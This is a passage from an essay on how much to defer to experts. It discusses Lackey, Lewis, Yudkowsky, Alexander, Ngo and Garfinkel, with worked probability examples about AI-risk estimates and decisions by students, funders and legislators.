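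People who weigh an expert's view against their own reasons can also count the same reason twice. Suppose the civil servant doubts the researcher mainly because chatbots only predict the next word. The researcher has certainly heard this, and he took it into account in arriving at 40 per cent. If she lowers his figure because of it, she counts it again. She has better grounds for adjusting the figure if she knows something he probably doesn't, such as an unpublished plan to regulate the companies.

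Lackey's last objection is that someone who has relied on one expert for years has had no need to look at other evidence, and so is left with very little if the expert turns out to be a fraud. Someone who has kept weighing the expert's claims against other evidence will lose less.

Lackey's alternative is to treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is always evidence to weigh and never something we have to accept. Jurors do this when they hear an expert witness from each side and then reach their own verdict. Advisers have to be reliable, but they also have to explain their reasons, listen and answer questions. Lackey argues that experts shouldn't flatly assert something they know only because somebody else told them. One of her cases is a cancer doctor who passes on a colleague's diagnosis without knowing the reasons for it, and so can't answer the patient's questions. A researcher who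 tells an audience that human-level AI will arrive in 2032, only because a colleague said so, fails the audience in the same way.

### When the authorities disagree

Preemption gives no guidance if the civil servant regards both Nadia and Owen as authorities. Their views contradict each other, so she can't accept both. If she chooses the one with more evidence behind it, she is weighing the evidence herself, which preemption is supposed to replace.

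Disagreement may even show that there are no authorities to follow. Sarah McGrath made this kind of argument about moral beliefs in 2008. If two people disagree and neither has more reason to think the other is mistaken than to think they themselves are, neither knows the answer. If expertise requires knowledge, a field full of such disagreements has no experts on the disputed questions. Lackey mentions two replies. People in the field may still be experts on the evidence and arguments, and one side may be reliably right even if nobody can tell which. Neither reply helps the civil servant decide whether to believe Nadia.

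On the total-evidence view, a reader can at least calculate an answer when experts disagree. Suppose, as before, that each expert endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. If one endorses a claim and another independently rejects it, a reader who started out 10 per cent confident in the claim should move to about 8 per cent. The two opinions nearly cancel out, which leaves her close to the guess she made as a novice. Her own opinion therefore matters most when the experts disagree, even though that is when she most needs their help.

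Lackey thinks advisers are easier to choose between than authorities. Even if the civil servant can't tell whether Nadia or Owen is more reliable, she can tell which of them explains the subject more clearly, listens better and is more open-minded. Lackey adds that disagreement between advisers is useful because it gives her more evidence to weigh.

This works well for a hospital's ethics consultant, who has to help a frightened family understand a decision. It is less convincing for predictions, because someone charming and clear can still be wrong. In the persuasion experiments, listeners couldn't tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. Good explanations help the civil servant mostly by giving her claims she can ask someone else to check.

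### Epistemic modesty

People interested in AI safety have had their own version of this dispute. Lewis (2017) argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that in virtually all cases people should give almost no weight to the view they find most persuasive, and should instead believe what an idealised consensus of experts would believe. Lewis reasons that a person's own impression should count only as much as that of anyone else who is equally well informed, so among thousands of such people it should count for almost nothing.

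In a public conversation (Lewis and Habryka, 2018), Lewis, a former doctor, gives the example of a man who puts his bins out and sees that none of his neighbours have. The man should conclude that he has the wrong day. Lewis applies the same reasoning to politics and says he has no particularly strong political views, because disagreement is a reason not to be confident.

Rice points out in *Epistemic deference* that a modest person tries to average many people's views, while a deferential person can choose a single expert and so hold very unusual opinions. For example, someone who adopts Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI will kill everyone is deferential but not at all modest.

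Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, agreed with much of Lewis's philosophy but thought people who tried to follow it would run into three problems. They have to decide who the experts are, they may themselves be the leading expert on a narrow question, and a group whose members all copy one another can rush to the same conclusion.

Lewis admitted that choosing the experts is hard, and gave an example that weakens his own case. Nearly all theologians believe in God, as do most people worldwide. Philosophers tend not to, but philosophers of religion, who have studied the question most, tend to believe. Perhaps the arguments persuaded them, or perhaps believers are more likely to take up the subject. Lewis compared the problem to gerrymandering, because a person can get almost any answer by adjusting who counts as an expert.

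A modest reader could likewise put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster at 0.38 per cent by following the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, or at 25 per cent by following the worried specialists at the start of the eight-week project. The questions weren't identical, but the choice of group accounts for much of the 65-fold difference.

Lewis judges expertise by accuracy, so he would follow superforecasters over intelligence analysts with a worse record, whatever their status. He and Habryka disagreed about how far general reasoning skill extends across fields. On whether cold fusion is possible, Habryka would be torn between trusting an average physicist and trusting a superforecaster who had spent a week on the question. Lewis was more doubtful that skill transfers this way, since people who are good at chess aren't necessarily good at Go or poker, and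 progress in many fields takes a lot of specific knowledge. He also thought that even if superforecasters can beat the specialists, a typical member of the audience can't and should still defer to the specialists.

Yudkowsky argued against modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, saying that outsiders can sometimes know better than the experts and can often tell when by looking at incentives. Nobody should expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who knew a price was wrong could profit by trading on it, and the trading would correct the price. But Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan had done enormous damage by creating too little money. Its officials didn't lose money by being wrong, and an outsider who knew better couldn't profit by correcting them, so he saw no strong reason to assume they were right. The bank later changed its policy, and he took what followed as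 support for his view.

This is a good reply to the idea that experts as a group always know best. But Yudkowsky agreed with professional economists who had already criticised the bank, so he was choosing between experts rather than overruling all of them. In another of his examples, standard light therapy hadn't relieved his wife's winter depression, so he filled their home with more than a hundred bulbs, and she improved. One recovery proves little, but trying the bulbs was cheap, and the couple could see the result within weeks.

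Hardly anyone in AI strategy loses money or a job over a bad estimate of extinction risk, so a consensus could easily be wrong. But these poor incentives don't make an outsider's own estimate any better, and she can't test it the way Yudkowsky tested the bulbs. Levy would add that it often takes expertise to judge which incentives distort a field. Readers can therefore use Yudkowsky's argument to justify doubting the experts on AI risk, but not to decide what to believe instead.

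### Someone who finds every argument convincing

Lewis would have people discount their own judgement because other people's is just as good. Scott Alexander's reason, in "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", is that some people can't tell good arguments from bad ones in certain fields. He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around supposed cosmic catastrophes, and finding him convincing. Then he read a rebuttal and found it obviously correct, until he read the reply to the rebuttal. He concluded that he could be argued into anything about ancient history, and that he should ignore the arguments and believe what most historians believe.

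Being convinced by an argument is weak evidence for its conclusion if the reader would be convinced almost as often when the conclusion was false. Suppose a clever essay on an unfamiliar subject would convince a reader 95 per cent of the time if its conclusion were true and 90 per cent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. If she gave the conclusion a 10 per cent chance before reading, the essay should raise that to only about 10.5 per cent, even if it feels overwhelming.

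A reader can test how far to trust her own judgment on a question by reading the best essay she can find on each side. If both convince her, her sense of being convinced is weak evidence on that subject. Reading them in both orders, or on different days, would help correct for people's tendency to favour whatever they read last.

Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most things, and distrusts it mainly for carefully constructed arguments in fields he knows little about. He also thinks some people have to follow strange arguments wherever they lead, or nobody would discover that a strange idea was true. His solution works for ancient history because historians broadly agree about Velikovsky. But experts' estimates of AI risk differ enormously, so a reader who stops listening to the arguments still has to choose which group of experts to believe.

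### What exactly is a reader deferring to?

So far, deferring has meant adopting someone's belief. Cotton-Barratt (2022) points out in *Deferring* that people can also defer about what to do, and that they may do so because of a formal or social expectation rather than because the other person knows better. A junior researcher who runs the experiment her manager chose may privately think it's a waste of time. Running it helps the team coordinate, but nobody should count her work as a second opinion in favour of it.

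The discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* was largely about this question. Ben Garfinkel wanted readers to give Yudkowsky's estimates less weight because his past predictions looked overconfident. Richard Ngo agreed about the overconfidence but would correct for it, for example by treating a claim that Yudkowsky considers 90 per cent likely as 45 per cent likely, and then give the corrected worldview a lot of weight. Ngo argued that few people have a coherent picture of the whole problem, and that readers who simply gave Yudkowsky less weight would end up following cautious people who had said very little.

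Ngo also thought that deference on large questions is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities matter less. Garfinkel answered that an innovative thinker may still give poor probabilities. He said that by 2022 readers of his post already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

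In his later reflections, Garfinkel said he would usually defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal, but he gave reasons not to assume that they make the best forecasters. The first person to take seriously the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. A pioneer may be attached to the theory, or may have been early only because they are confident about everything. People who dismissed an idea and later accepted it have at least shown they can change their minds.

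Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Ngo's position suited researchers, whose job is to find new ideas, but not people who have to make decisions now. His examples included a funder choosing between AI safety and preventing pandemics. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99 per cent. If that were right, preventing human extinction from a pandemic would matter in only one future in 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the rest. At 50 per cent, it would matter in one future in two. So the funder's estimate of what pandemic work is worth would change by a factor of 5,000. (Shah later became less sure that the figure was really Yudkowsky's.)

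Ngo replied that a funder can't take one number from a worldview and ignore the rest. Yudkowsky also thinks money has little chance of making AI safe, so on his view AI safety is a worse buy than it would seem from the 99.99 per cent alone. *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo 2022) develops this into a general method. In its example, a student asks two people about applying to MIT. One thinks she will probably get in but regret going, and the other thinks she would love it but has almost no chance. If she averages their answers to each question separately, she will conclude that she has a fair chance of a fairly good outcome, although neither adviser thinks the application is worth much effort.

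Ngo therefore recommends asking what the person should do according to each worldview, and combining the advice instead of the probabilities. Much of the advice may not depend on exact numbers. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a dangerous technology within ten years will probably recommend the same safety work as someone who thinks the chance is 90 per cent.

Shah restates the method as choosing a panel, giving each person a weight, and dividing resources in proportion. He thinks this is reasonable but notes that the allocation still depends heavily on the weights. If a funder lowers Yudkowsky's weight from 0.5 to 0.3, a fifth of the budget goes elsewhere. Ngo thinks the weights should ideally depend on how well each person's past advice would have worked, though he admits this is harder to measure than the accuracy of their predictions.

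Ngo seems right about ideas. Reading about a bad idea takes an afternoon, while never hearing of a good one can set a reader back years, so it is reasonable to follow original thinkers who are often wrong. But on probabilities, Garfinkel seems right. Ngo's correction also needs data that nobody has, because no one can measure how overconfident a person is about catastrophe when none of the forecasts has resolved. Halving the 90 per cent is therefore a guess, as dividing it by ten would be.

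### A student, a funder and a legislator

How much any of this matters depends on what the reader has to decide.

| | Student choosing a research topic | Funder | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who mainly pays for a mistake? | The student, in months or years of work | Projects that get no money, and whoever they would have helped | Everyone the law affects |
| What can they check? | Whether a small version of the project works | What earlier grants produced, and what independent reviewers say | What current systems do, and how experts answer each other |
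| What does deference do to the variety of views? | Reduces it if many students follow the same person | Reduces it if researchers adopt views that attract grants | Can make one view compulsory |

A student should probably defer to experts a good deal on facts, such as which methods other people have already tried. She has less reason to adopt an expert's ranking of topics, because the expert doesn't know what she is good at and she can change direction after a few months. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of alignment papers less than a 1 per cent chance of helping someone become an effective researcher, while Shah himself would say more than 50 per cent. A new student doesn't have to decide who is right, since she can read three of the papers and Yudkowsky's objections to them in a week.

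The field also benefits if students don't all defer to the same person. Suppose ten students choose between two approaches, one with a 30 per cent chance of working and the other with a 20 per cent chance. Suppose also that five people are enough to test each approach and that their outcomes are independent. If all ten students follow the best available advice and choose the more promising approach, the field has a 30 per cent chance of finding one that works. If they split evenly, the chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 per cent. Students who take the 20 per cent option accept worse odds for themselves, so supervisors or funders may have to reward them for choosing it.

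A funder's mistakes can do more harm. Garfinkel thought that overestimating the danger from AI could lead funders, career advisers and people choosing careers to make worse decisions. A funder who overestimates the danger by trusting one confident person may neglect other serious problems. But unlike most students, a funder can back several views at once. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has written that it finds more than one worldview plausible and is drawn to opportunities that look good under only some of them. Ngo notes that splitting a budget between worldviews sacrifices less by each one's standards than one might expect, because each share can fund the projects that matter most under that worldview.

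A funder should still avoid averaging experts' answers question by question, as the MIT applicant did. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that companies will need a tool to detect hidden goals in AI systems, but only a 10 per cent chance that a particular project will produce one. Owen's estimates are the reverse, 10 per cent for the need and 90 per cent for the project's success. Both put the chance that the project will be useful at 9 per cent. A funder who averages their answers first gets 50 per cent for each question and so 25 per cent for the project, nearly three times what either expert believes.

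How accurate a funder's probabilities need to be depends on the grant. Ngo did a rough calculation for a project whose value depends on a few of Yudkowsky's key claims, supposing that he gives them a 10 per cent chance of being right. A funder who gives 70 per cent of the weight to Ngo's figure and 30 per cent to Yudkowsky's corrected 45 per cent gets 20.5 per cent, about twice Ngo's own. Ngo thinks a factor of two rarely changes a decision about AI safety grants, because so much else is uncertain. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that nearly every strategy in nuclear policy might prevent a war or cause one, so a factor of two can decide whether a grant is expected to do more good than harm.

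Funders also affect what other people believe, or at least what they say. If a large funder adopts one expert's view, researchers who share it get jobs, and those who don't may leave or keep quiet. A few years later, the funder may find that most of the field agrees with the expert. Paying a few capable critics to argue against the view is a fairly cheap way to keep the disagreement visible.

A legislator's mistakes in either direction affect everyone, and a bad law may be hard to repeal. If a law requires companies to use one safety method because an eminent researcher recommends it, they also have less reason to develop a better one. A law that requires a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it depends less on that researcher being right.

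Ngo's method is hardest to apply to a vote, since a single vote can't be split 30/70 between two experts who disagree. He accepts that a choice between two options will look terrible to somebody, but thinks real decisions usually leave room for compromise. For example, a legislator can often add a review date or limit a law to the largest models.

The legislator may also find that the experts' disagreement doesn't affect her vote. Suppose Nadia puts the chance of a disaster costing £1,000 billion at 50 per cent, Owen puts it at 1 per cent, and both accept that a certain law would halve the risk. If the law costs £1 billion, it is worth passing as long as the chance is above 0.2 per cent, so she can vote for it whichever of them is right. If it costs £50 billion, the chance has to be above 10 per cent, so Nadia would vote for it and Owen against. Averaging their estimates makes sense here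 because they disagree about only one number, and the average exceeds 10 per cent if Nadia's estimate gets more than about 18 per cent of the weight. The legislator only has to decide whether it deserves more than that, not exactly how much it deserves.
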